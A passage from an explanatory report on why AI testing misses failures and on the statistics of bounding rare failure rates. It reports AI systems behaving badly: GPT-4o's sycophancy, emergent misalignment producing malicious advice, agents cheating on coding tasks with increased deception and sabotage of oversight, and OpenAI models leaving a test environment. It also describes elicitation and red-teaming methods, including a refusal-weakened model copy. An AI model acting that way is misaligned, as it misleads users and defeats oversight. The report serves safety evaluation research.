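In OpenAI's early assessment, several changes that had each looked beneficial alone combined to make the model sycophantic. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI evaluated the combined model before launch but had no test for sycophancy. The user trial was also poorly suited to catching the problem because it relied partly on the same ratings, and a model that has learned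 to please raters will probably do well in a trial that measures whether they are pleased.

Within two days of completing the release, OpenAI saw from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version the next day. It has not said what share of conversations were affected, so the case does not show how common the failure was. OpenAI afterwards added tests for sycophancy and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good.

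Developers are even less likely to measure a property that seems unrelated to the change they have made. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with answers that contained security flaws. A developer checking such a model would naturally look at the code it writes. When the researchers asked it about other subjects, it sometimes gave openly malicious answers, a side effect they called emergent misalignment.

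Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and also found it with other kinds of training data, including bad advice on health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on good advice about the same subjects did not have this effect.

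Such models misbehave at different rates in different studies. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) put 168 questions from outside the training subject to three fine-tuned models, eight times each. The models trained on medical, financial and sports material gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a small open model gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before fine-tuning, but over 40% of its answers were misaligned after training on wrong advice. The rate also depends heavily on the questions, and those about safety and harm generally drew the most misaligned answers. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the effect as broad but uneven. A developer who tests a model with a short list of questions could therefore easily underestimate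 the problem.

Wang and colleagues traced the effect to patterns of internal activity that resemble characters the model learned from its original training text. They named the most influential pattern the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Apparently, training on bad answers in one subject can bring out a character that gives bad answers in many subjects. Further training on only about 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

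It is less clear how often developers would cause emergent misalignment by accident, because these experiments mostly used data that researchers had made bad on purpose. Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment in models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks, although deception and sabotage of oversight increased. Data written by people produced broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned one had become slightly incoherent. Emergent misalignment is therefore evidence that training can have side effects where a developer would not think to look, but it does not show that a product passed its tests and then harmed users.

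### Parts tested without the whole

Developers mostly test a language model by having one copy of it talk to one user. Companies are now exploring teams of AI agents, which are models that use tools such as file editors to carry out tasks and can message each other. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

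In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a condition that the instructions described as fatal if missed. The instructions set two goals: catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27. Even with no unnecessary treatment, the average cost would then be

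(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

which meant that the agents could not meet both goals and had to choose which to sacrifice. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five models from Anthropic.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams of agents than for those built by single agents. That would mean missing 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, but only 5 and 1 for the remaining two. On a second task, building a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore could not have predicted the team results on one task from single-agent tests or from team results on the other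 task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams tended to stay within their own assignments. Mythos Preview's teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on patient records, to notice the missed cases, and to try to fix those they noticed. Across the five models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task but only 16% on the recommender task, which could have been chance. Because the researchers observed these behaviours without controlling them, the 84% does not prove what caused the gap.

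Some obvious remedies did not work reliably, including having agents review each other's work, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The best results came from giving one agent authority over the safety of the whole program and having the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. With these changes, teams did as well as single agents on the sepsis task.

The study probably overstates how much less safe a typical team is than a single model. The researchers chose both software tasks because earlier work had already found a gap there, and they deliberately made the goals conflict. They also tested only Anthropic's models. When the task was writing consulting proposals, one older model showed a clear gap and most of the others showed smaller ones. The study does establish that a model that behaves well alone may not do so in a team, and that finding out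 requires testing the team.

### Failures of knowledge and of organisation

A useful way to classify a missed failure is to ask whether the developer would have caught it by acting on what its own staff already knew. If so, the failure was one of organisation, and if not, it was one of knowledge. The cases then divide as follows:

| Case | Why tests missed it | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial images | Condition not sampled | Knowledge |
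| Ring attacks in Go | Condition not sampled | Knowledge |
| Emergent misalignment | Property not measured | Knowledge |
| Unsafe agent teams | Whole not tested | Knowledge at first |
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | Property not measured, warning discounted | Organisation |

The classification can change over time. Before 2025, a developer had little reason to ask a model fine-tuned on code for its views on ruling the world, but a developer who omits such questions now is ignoring published research. Similarly, a company that tests only single agents and then sells a team of them can no longer claim the risk was unknown.

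GPT-4o's sycophancy was an organisational failure because OpenAI could have caught it with what it already knew, either by building a test for a risk its staff had discussed or by giving more weight to the testers who were uneasy. The decision to release the model was less careless than it looks in hindsight, since testers often have vague doubts about a new model and a company that let every doubt block a release would release very little. But OpenAI could have investigated the doubts before deciding. In a more serious case, OpenAI models left their test environment in 2026 and reached Hugging Face's systems, weeks after warning signs had appeared, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

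Developers can usually fix failures of organisation with existing methods, such as a new test, a person with clear responsibility or a rule about who can stop a release. Failures of knowledge need research, which may not produce a fix. Developers have known about adversarial examples since 2013 and about the ring attack since 2022, but defences against both remain incomplete.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that the most consequential failures are often harder to see than any of these. For example, staff may gradually stop checking an AI system's advice because it is usually right, and then miss advice that is plausible but wrong. The article is a perspective piece and does not estimate how common such failures are. If Kasneci and Kasneci are right, lists of known failures will contain too many dramatic cases and too few gradual ones.

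### Why a list of surprises gives no failure rate

It would be a mistake to conclude from these cases that testing usually fails. To know how often tests miss a problem, one would need to calculate

share missed = problems missed / (problems missed + problems caught)

and a list of surprises contains only problems that tests missed. If developers missed five problems and caught five, they missed half. If they missed the same five and caught 495, they missed 1%. The list would look identical in both cases.

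Developers do catch problems, but those cases attract less attention. Wang, Gleave and colleagues mention in passing that KataGo's design included protections against some weaknesses already found in earlier Go programs. OpenAI's staff exposed failures in a newer model by using it. A problem that a developer finds and fixes before release may get a few lines in a system card, the document that companies publish about a new model's safety testing, or no public mention. OpenAI notes that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, but it does not say in its account of the sycophancy failure how many problems its reviewers caught in them.

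The cases were also not a random sample of AI systems in use. Researchers built the adversarial images, trained the Go adversaries, wrote most of the bad advice and chose team tasks with a known gap. Of the five cases in the table, only GPT-4o's sycophancy arose from an ordinary product release and reached ordinary users. The high rates in the other four come from deliberate attempts to produce a failure, so they don't measure a typical user's chance of encountering one.

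Testing can also look better than it is because the count of missed problems includes only those that someone later noticed and made public. Sycophancy was visible to anyone who used ChatGPT, and users complained within days. If a model gave slightly worse medical advice to one group of patients, people might not notice for years. Companies may also keep quiet about failures in systems that only their own staff use.

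Researchers could get closer to a real rate by choosing a set of releases before anyone knows how they will turn out. For each release, the developer would record every problem its tests found, and outside investigators would search for further problems over a fixed period, such as a year. The resulting rate would still be a minimum, because it would leave out any problem that both the developer and the investigators missed.

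## How much does a run of tests without failures show?

Developers can use a count of tests to set an upper limit on how often a system is likely to fail, which they can't do with a list of surprising failures. Suppose a language model answers 10,000 test queries and reviewers find nothing wrong. The failure rate may still be above zero, because a test of that size can easily miss a rare failure. The result only rules out failure rates high enough that the reviewers would probably have seen at least one failure.

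### The rule of three

Let *p* be the probability that the model fails on one query, and *n* the number of queries. If *p* stays the same throughout and one failure does not make another more likely, the chance of *n* clean answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians often treat a chance below 5% as too small to accept. On that convention, the highest failure rate compatible with a clean run is the solution of

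(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

If a system passes *n* tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. The 99% bound is about 4.6/*n*. If one of the *n* tests fails, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/*n*.

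The 95% means that if the failure rate were above 3/*n*, *n* tests without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% chance that the rate is below 3/*n*, because that chance also depends on how plausible a high rate was before testing.

After 10,000 queries without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. A service that handles a billion queries a day could fail up to 300,000 times a day without contradicting the test results. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the tests alone cannot show that. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 3 billion queries without a failure, and someone would have to check every answer.

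The same arithmetic applies to systems that run continuously. A common target for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this target takes about 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. With 10,000 machines running at once, it would still take about 34 years.

### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

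Two papers from 1993 made this case about ordinary software. In one, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system that should fail on no more than one ten-hour mission in a billion. At that rate, testers running a single copy would wait an average of 1,141,550 years to see one failure. Butler and Finelli then examined two shortcuts and found that neither worked.

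One shortcut is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach its reliability target after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years to appear. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

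The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in a trillion runs, or roughly once in 100 million hours at one run per second. If the versions tend to fail on the same inputs, the system could fail as often as once in 100 hours. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment that ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Proving independence at the required level would take as much testing as the shortcut was meant to avoid. A developer who uses one AI model to check another has the same problem, since both may miss the same things.

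Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how long a system is likely to keep working after a period without failure. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and has seen *t*₀ clean hours, they derive

Probability of at least *t* more clean hours = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After a system runs for 1,000 hours without failing, it has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing and about one chance in 1,000 of running another million. It takes a billion hours of failure-free testing to give an even chance of another billion. Someone who can test for only 1,000 hours but wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours essentially has to believe before the test begins that the system will reach a million.

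Systems that act rarely are an exception, if testers can run them much faster than in real use. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a day could get through the necessary tests in about 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. Few systems that control a moving vehicle qualify, because they have to respond many times a second.

### What earlier evidence can save

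Road deaths are rare per mile but common in total, so people have a good idea of the rate that driverless cars have to beat. In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no worse. The rule of three gives the same answer:

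3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. That distance is the minimum for testing the death rate, because it assumes no deaths occur. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Reported injuries are some 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to test the injury rate.

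These calculations leave out everything engineers know about the car before it goes on the road. Bayesian inference can include that knowledge. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and revises it as the miles accumulate. But nobody can justify a complete prior for something as rare as a fatal crash. When the data contain few failures or none, the conclusion depends heavily on details of the prior that the assessor chose for convenience.

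Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, propose a more cautious method, conservative Bayesian inference, which works as follows:

1. The assessor states only a limited belief, such as being 90% confident that the car meets its engineering goal. In their example, the goal is to be 100 times safer than human drivers.
2. Infinitely many priors fit that belief. The method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the claim the assessor wants to make, here that the car is at least as safe as human drivers.
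3. For a record with no deaths, the worst prior has only two possibilities. Either the car exactly meets its goal, or it is very slightly too dangerous for the claim to be true.
4. The assessor updates this prior with the miles driven, and whatever confidence results is the minimum that the stated belief supports.

Let θ be the prior confidence that the car meets its goal, *g* the death rate per mile at that goal, and *p* the death rate in the claim. After *n* miles without a death, the minimum confidence in the claim is

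θ(1 − *g*)ⁿ / [ θ(1 − *g*)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ ]

Setting this to 95% and solving for *n* gives the number of miles. Zhao and colleagues report the results for priors of 10% and 90%, and the other two rows follow from the same formula:

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles without a death for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
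| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

The last row shows that a strong prior is why fewer test miles are needed. An assessor who is already 95% sure that the car is 100 times safer than people is also at least 95% sure that it is as safe as people, and does not need to test it. With the 90% prior, the 69 million miles raise the assessor's confidence only from 90% to 95%. Nearly all of the final confidence comes from the prior, so the prior needs its own evidence.

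Zhao and colleagues suggest that some of this evidence could come from a simple backup system that uses no machine learning and can bring the car to a safe stop. Engineers know how to verify such systems. Even so, Zhao and colleagues say that justifying a strong enough prior for driverless cars is an unsolved problem.

A manufacturer might instead point to its past successes. If every one of *n* earlier products met its target and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will meet its target at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes would give 11/12, or about 92%, which seems enough for the strong prior. But the manufacturer would have to know that ten similar cars really were 100 times safer than human drivers. By the rule of three, showing that for even one of them would take more than 27 billion miles without a death.

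Conservative inference also requires many more test miles if a failure occurs. Suppose one person dies during testing and the manufacturer wants to claim a rate of no more than 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles. Starting from the 90% prior, the manufacturer would need 3.88 billion miles in total. A standard Bayesian calculation that treats all failure rates as equally likely beforehand would require only 1.15 billion.

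### When tests do not resemble use

All these results depend on the tests being independent, and often they are not. Suppose the 10,000 clean queries are 100 questions, each worded 100 ways. If the model gets either every wording of a question right or every wording wrong, the developer has run only 100 independent trials. The bound is then 3%, 100 times higher than it seemed.

Tests also have to reflect the inputs the system will receive after deployment. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) treats reliability as a property that depends on what users do, so its method weights test results by how often each kind of input occurs in use. The cow classifier from earlier, for example, mislabels 38% of cows on sand. If 1% of a farm's photographs show cows on sand, these errors affect about 0.4% of its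 photographs. On a desert farm where the figure is 80%, the same classifier's errors affect about 30%.

Weighting cannot help with kinds of input that the tests left out altogether. Let *u* be the share of real inputs unlike anything in the tests. Then

overall failure rate = (1 − *u*) × failure rate on familiar inputs + *u* × failure rate on unfamiliar inputs

Clean tests limit only the failure rate on familiar inputs. In the worst case, the system fails on every unfamiliar one. If 1% of real inputs are unfamiliar, the 95% bound becomes

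0.99 × 3/*n* + 0.01

| Clean tests | Bound on familiar inputs | Worst-case bound on all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | About 2% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | About 1.03% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | About 1.0003% |

The upper bound on the failure rate cannot fall below 1%, however many tests the developer runs. For a service with a billion queries a day, that allows up to 10 million failures a day.

Hardly any system would do this badly. Models often handle unfamiliar inputs well, and if this one failed on only one in 100 of them, those failures would add just 0.01 percentage points to the overall failure rate. But the tests provide no evidence of how often the model fails on unfamiliar inputs. A random sample of real queries would, but the developer has none before release. Queries sent to an older model may be a poor substitute if people use the new one differently.

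### What an update does to old evidence

A failure rate applies to a particular version of a system. When a developer changes the model, the old tests are useful only to the extent that the new version resembles the old. A well-meant change can go badly wrong, as the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic showed. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make the system.

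Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculate what this uncertainty costs. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the claim of matching human safety under the 90% prior. The manufacturer then updates the software and wants to make the same claim for the new version. The number of extra miles depends on how sure it is that the update has not made the car more dangerous:

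| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

With a 1% doubt that the new version is no worse than the old, the new version needs more than a quarter as many test miles as the old one did. With a 20% doubt, it needs well over twice as many. Ignoring the old version and starting again would take fewer miles, 69 million, but only if the manufacturer had fresh grounds for 90% confidence that the new version met the engineering goal. This calculation assumes only that the manufacturer believes the new version is probably no worse than the old.

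Moving the same car to a different city involves the same calculation, because the roads change even if the software does not.

A long history of successful updates does not settle whether the latest one is safe. Zhao and colleagues studied 51 months of test data from Waymo, which now runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Human drivers had to take over from its cars 528 times in that period. Statistical models could forecast the distance to the next takeover, and the best estimate at the end of the period was 7,000 to 8,000 miles. Such forecasts help with planning, but they assume that the latest update follows the trend. If the update has made the car much worse, the forecast will not change until the next failure.

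### What Waymo's record establishes

Waymo's record shows how much operating evidence can do when there is a great deal of it. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo's own analysis compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
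|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The reduction in injury crashes is too large to be luck. There were about 180, where human drivers would have had about 1,020, and chance would typically move a count of 180 by no more than about 26 either way. The figure for serious crashes is less precise because there were only about three, against an expected 58. A count of three is compatible with a long-run average of nearly nine, which would still be a reduction of about 85%.

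Deaths are much harder to assess, and Waymo counts them together with serious injuries. At the 2013 national rate, 271 million miles of driving would lead to about three deaths. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation.

There are reasons to take the comparison seriously despite Waymo's interest in the result. The company publishes the underlying data, and its researchers have described the methods in peer-reviewed journals. It also adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The one large correction in its favour raises the human injury rate to account for crashes that nobody reports to the police. This correction assumes that about a third of injury crashes go unreported, which is too few to explain an 82% difference.

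An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety was also favourable, but less so. It examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than among human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers, while Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes there. The two results cover different periods and types of crash, so they could both be right, but the disagreement is a reason for caution about figures for a single city.

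The comparison leaves out some important conditions. Its human crash rates exclude freeways, and the cities it covers get little or no snow. It also pools results from successive software versions, so it describes the average of those versions better than the latest one.

Events in November 2026 showed why the freeway exclusion matters. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's freeway driving after three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. In a separate incident, a Waymo car had tried to pass police officers who were holding back traffic. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department found "an imminent hazard to public safety" and that Waymo stopped freeway rides in every market where it offered them.

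Similar incidents had already occurred on 18 May, and the problem returned despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's attempts to correct it, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). The May repairs illustrate Littlewood and Strigini's warning that developers cannot assume a fix has worked.

The restriction is consistent with the 82%, which concerns injury crashes on surface streets. If a car drives into a closed lane without hurting anyone or setting off an airbag, the incident is not counted in either row of the table. Waymo's record is therefore very good evidence that its cars have caused less harm than human drivers would have on the same streets, but much weaker evidence about how safely they would drive on a freeway at night with workers in the road. Waymo itself uses a broader review to judge whether each version is safe enough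 to release, and does not treat the record as proof.

### A statistical certificate

Waymo could collect this evidence only by putting its cars on the road. Regulators would like similar evidence before a system is released, but the EU's AI Act and other major frameworks set neither a maximum failure rate nor a method for measuring it. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a certificate to fill both gaps. A public authority would first set a maximum failure rate and define the range of conditions it covers. For an automatic braking system, these might include glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise in the camera. The developer would then use two statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to show that the system meets the limit.

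RoMA measures how reliably a network handles small random changes to one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian. It works in four steps:

1. It makes many randomly altered copies of the photograph, keeping the changes within a set limit.
2. It runs each copy through the network and records the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong label.
3. It tests whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they do not, it rescales them and tries again.
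4. It uses the curve to calculate the probability that a random change would push the wrong label's score above a danger threshold.

The normal curve lets RoMA estimate failure rates far lower than the samples alone could show. Suppose 1,000 altered photographs give an average wrong-label score of 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the danger threshold is 0.50. The threshold is six standard deviations above the average, and a score that high has a probability of about one in a billion on a normal curve. With the same 1,000 photographs, the rule of three could only bound the failure rate at three in 1,000.

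The estimate is therefore reliable only if the scores follow the curve far beyond the range of the samples. Suppose that one alteration in 10,000 puts a patch of glare over the pedestrian, and the network fails. There is a 90% chance that 1,000 samples would include no such case. The scores could then pass the test for normality, and RoMA would estimate a failure rate of one in a billion when the true rate was 100,000 times higher. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling could miss a narrow weakness and lead to an unsafe system being certified.

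The evidence in RoMA's favour comes from much less demanding cases. On small aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons, its estimates were within 1% of the exact answer. When researchers added typing errors to the input of language models, the scores often failed the normality test, which removes RoMA's formal guarantee. Its estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true values in an exhaustive check. But the models in that check failed on about 6% of the altered inputs, so the result is little evidence that RoMA can accurately estimate a failure rate of one in a billion.

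gRoMA extends the method from one photograph to a whole category, such as all photographs of pedestrians. It applies RoMA to a random selection, averages the results and adds a margin of error from a theorem called Hoeffding's inequality. This margin does not depend on the bell curve, but it shrinks slowly. For a margin *t* with 99% confidence, the number of photographs needed is

*m* = ln(100) / (2*t*²)

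Levy and Perl illustrate the certificate with a braking system that may fail at most once in a billion hours, and they set the limit for gRoMA's result at the same one in a billion. With *t* = 10⁻⁹, the formula requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ photographs, even if RoMA gives each one a failure probability of zero. That is 500 million times as many as the number of tests without a failure that would give the same bound and confidence by simple counting. The braking example is a proof of concept, and no real system has received such a certificate.

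The proposal is more useful for modest targets. If the authority could accept a margin of one in 100, the developer would need about 23,000 photographs, which is practical. The authority would also have to announce the failure rate it would accept, and outsiders could repeat the test without access to the network's parameters. The certificate would not cover deliberate attacks or conditions outside the stated range, and the developer would have to repeat the process after any material update.

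## Can testing find rare failures and failures nobody listed?

A developer who simply counts failures needs about 3 billion answers without a particular failure to show that it happens at most once in a billion queries. Researchers have found ways to learn more from each test, but the right method depends on whether anyone has identified the failure. A developer who worries that a model will explain how to make a nerve agent knows what to look for and wants to know how often it will happen. If nobody has thought of a failure, developers can't count how often it happens until someone notices it.

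### Forecasting a known failure

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so a query that gets a refusal on the first try may get a harmful answer on the thousandth. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five small models. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the questions, but when the model answered each question 10,000 times, 74% of the questions got at least one harmful answer. An AI judge marked the answers, and a judge that raised a false alarm once in 10,000 answers would flag about 63% of questions even if every answer were safe. But the figure for Olmo-3-7B was only 17.9%, which suggests that false alarms were rarer than one in 10,000.

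Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this randomness to make forecasts. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a random answer to it shows the behaviour in question. Two queries that drew nothing but refusals in testing may have very different elicitation probabilities, say one in 10,000 and one in a billion. The riskiest queries cause much of the harm, so the method forecasts how risky the worst query will be in a much larger set:

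1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of every test query.
2. Turn each *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high:

   ln(share of queries scoring at least ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

4. For a deployment with *n* queries, set the share to 1/*n*, which gives ψ = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*, and turn this score back into a probability.

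The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the one called a Gumbel tail.

In practice, every tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent of the worst probability by the same proportion. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the forecast assumes that it will keep doing so:

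| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

A developer with these results might have seen no harmful answers, but could expect 100,000 queries in deployment to include a query that produces a harmful answer about once in 60 tries.

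To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write queries asking for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their forecasts of the worst query, including those from only 100 test queries, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they falsely reassure developers. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did so 72% of the time.

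Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating any answers, but a model could give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment, the team generated answers and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the query most likely to produce the keyword would do so with a probability above one half.

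The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. That is plausible for a developer who tests on last month's traffic and expects next month's to be similar. The assumption fails if attackers study the model and change their approach, or if people use a more capable model for new purposes. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this, and they checked forecasts only for deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test. A popular service would need a much longer extrapolation. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains agents so that a small test gives a better forecast of their worst cases.

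### Outputs too rare to sample

Estimating an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 by asking the same question over and over takes tens of thousands of answers. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling. They make an unsafe copy of the model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity that weakens its tendency to refuse. The copy gives harmful answers often, and the researchers correct for this by weighting each one:

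estimated probability = average of (chance of this answer from the original / chance of this answer from the copy), counting harmless answers as zero

Suppose the original gives one particular harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the copy gives it once in ten. Among 500 answers from the copy, about 50 will be harmful, and each counts as 0.001 because the original is 1,000 times less likely to give it. The estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. Five hundred answers from the original would probably include no harmful ones. In the researchers' experiments, importance sampling matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, although it requires access to the model's parameters.

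The same study found that harmless-looking changes in wording often shifted the risk by several powers of ten. Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, had an estimated chance of 5 in a trillion of answering harmfully when asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. When the question asked for ways to "belittle" someone instead, the chance was 1.5 in 1,000. This was the worst of 25 rewordings, and an estimate as low as 5 in a trillion is very uncertain. A forecast can therefore be wrong if the test queries vary less in wording than real ones.

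Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a harder case, in which testers may be unable to find even one input that causes the failure. They fed random strings of text to very small language models and tried to estimate how often each model would output one particular word or word fragment. They used about 4 billion runs to establish the true probabilities, which lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, but allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs.

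One of their methods can estimate the probability of a rare output without ever producing it. It records the model's internal state at the end of each run, splits the state into two parts and assumes that the parts vary independently, so that the first part from any run can be combined with the second part from any other. This turns 65,000 real states into about 4 billion artificial ones, some of which would produce the rare output. Importance sampling, which searches for inputs that cause the output, was more accurate in these tests, but some searches are hopeless. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen code, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate because the codes are effectively random.

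Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replaced the independence assumption with a series of smaller steps. A one-in-a-million event can be broken into six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. Their program keeps the internal states that come closest to producing the output, makes variations of them, raises the threshold and repeats. Which method worked best depended on how the scoring weighted errors. The new method was often more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. The older method tends to overestimate, which helped it when the scoring penalized underestimates heavily, as a developer worried about catastrophes might want.

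These methods are still far from able to rule out a catastrophe in a commercial model. Wu and Hilton's largest model had four layers, and the failure they studied was a single forbidden word, which a filter could easily block. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) tested commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, using only prompts and responses. They needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate the probability that a model gives a wastefully long answer. But they used a formula to turn random numbers into prompts, and they warn that these probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in actual use.

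### Red teams and auditing agents

All of these methods start with a definition of the failure. To find failures that nobody has defined, developers use red teaming, in which people or programs search for ways to make a system fail. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes two forms. In scenario-based probing, experts check whether a model will help with specified steps, such as those of a particular crime. Goal-based probing leaves more room for unexpected results, because experts start with a broad aim, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model can get.

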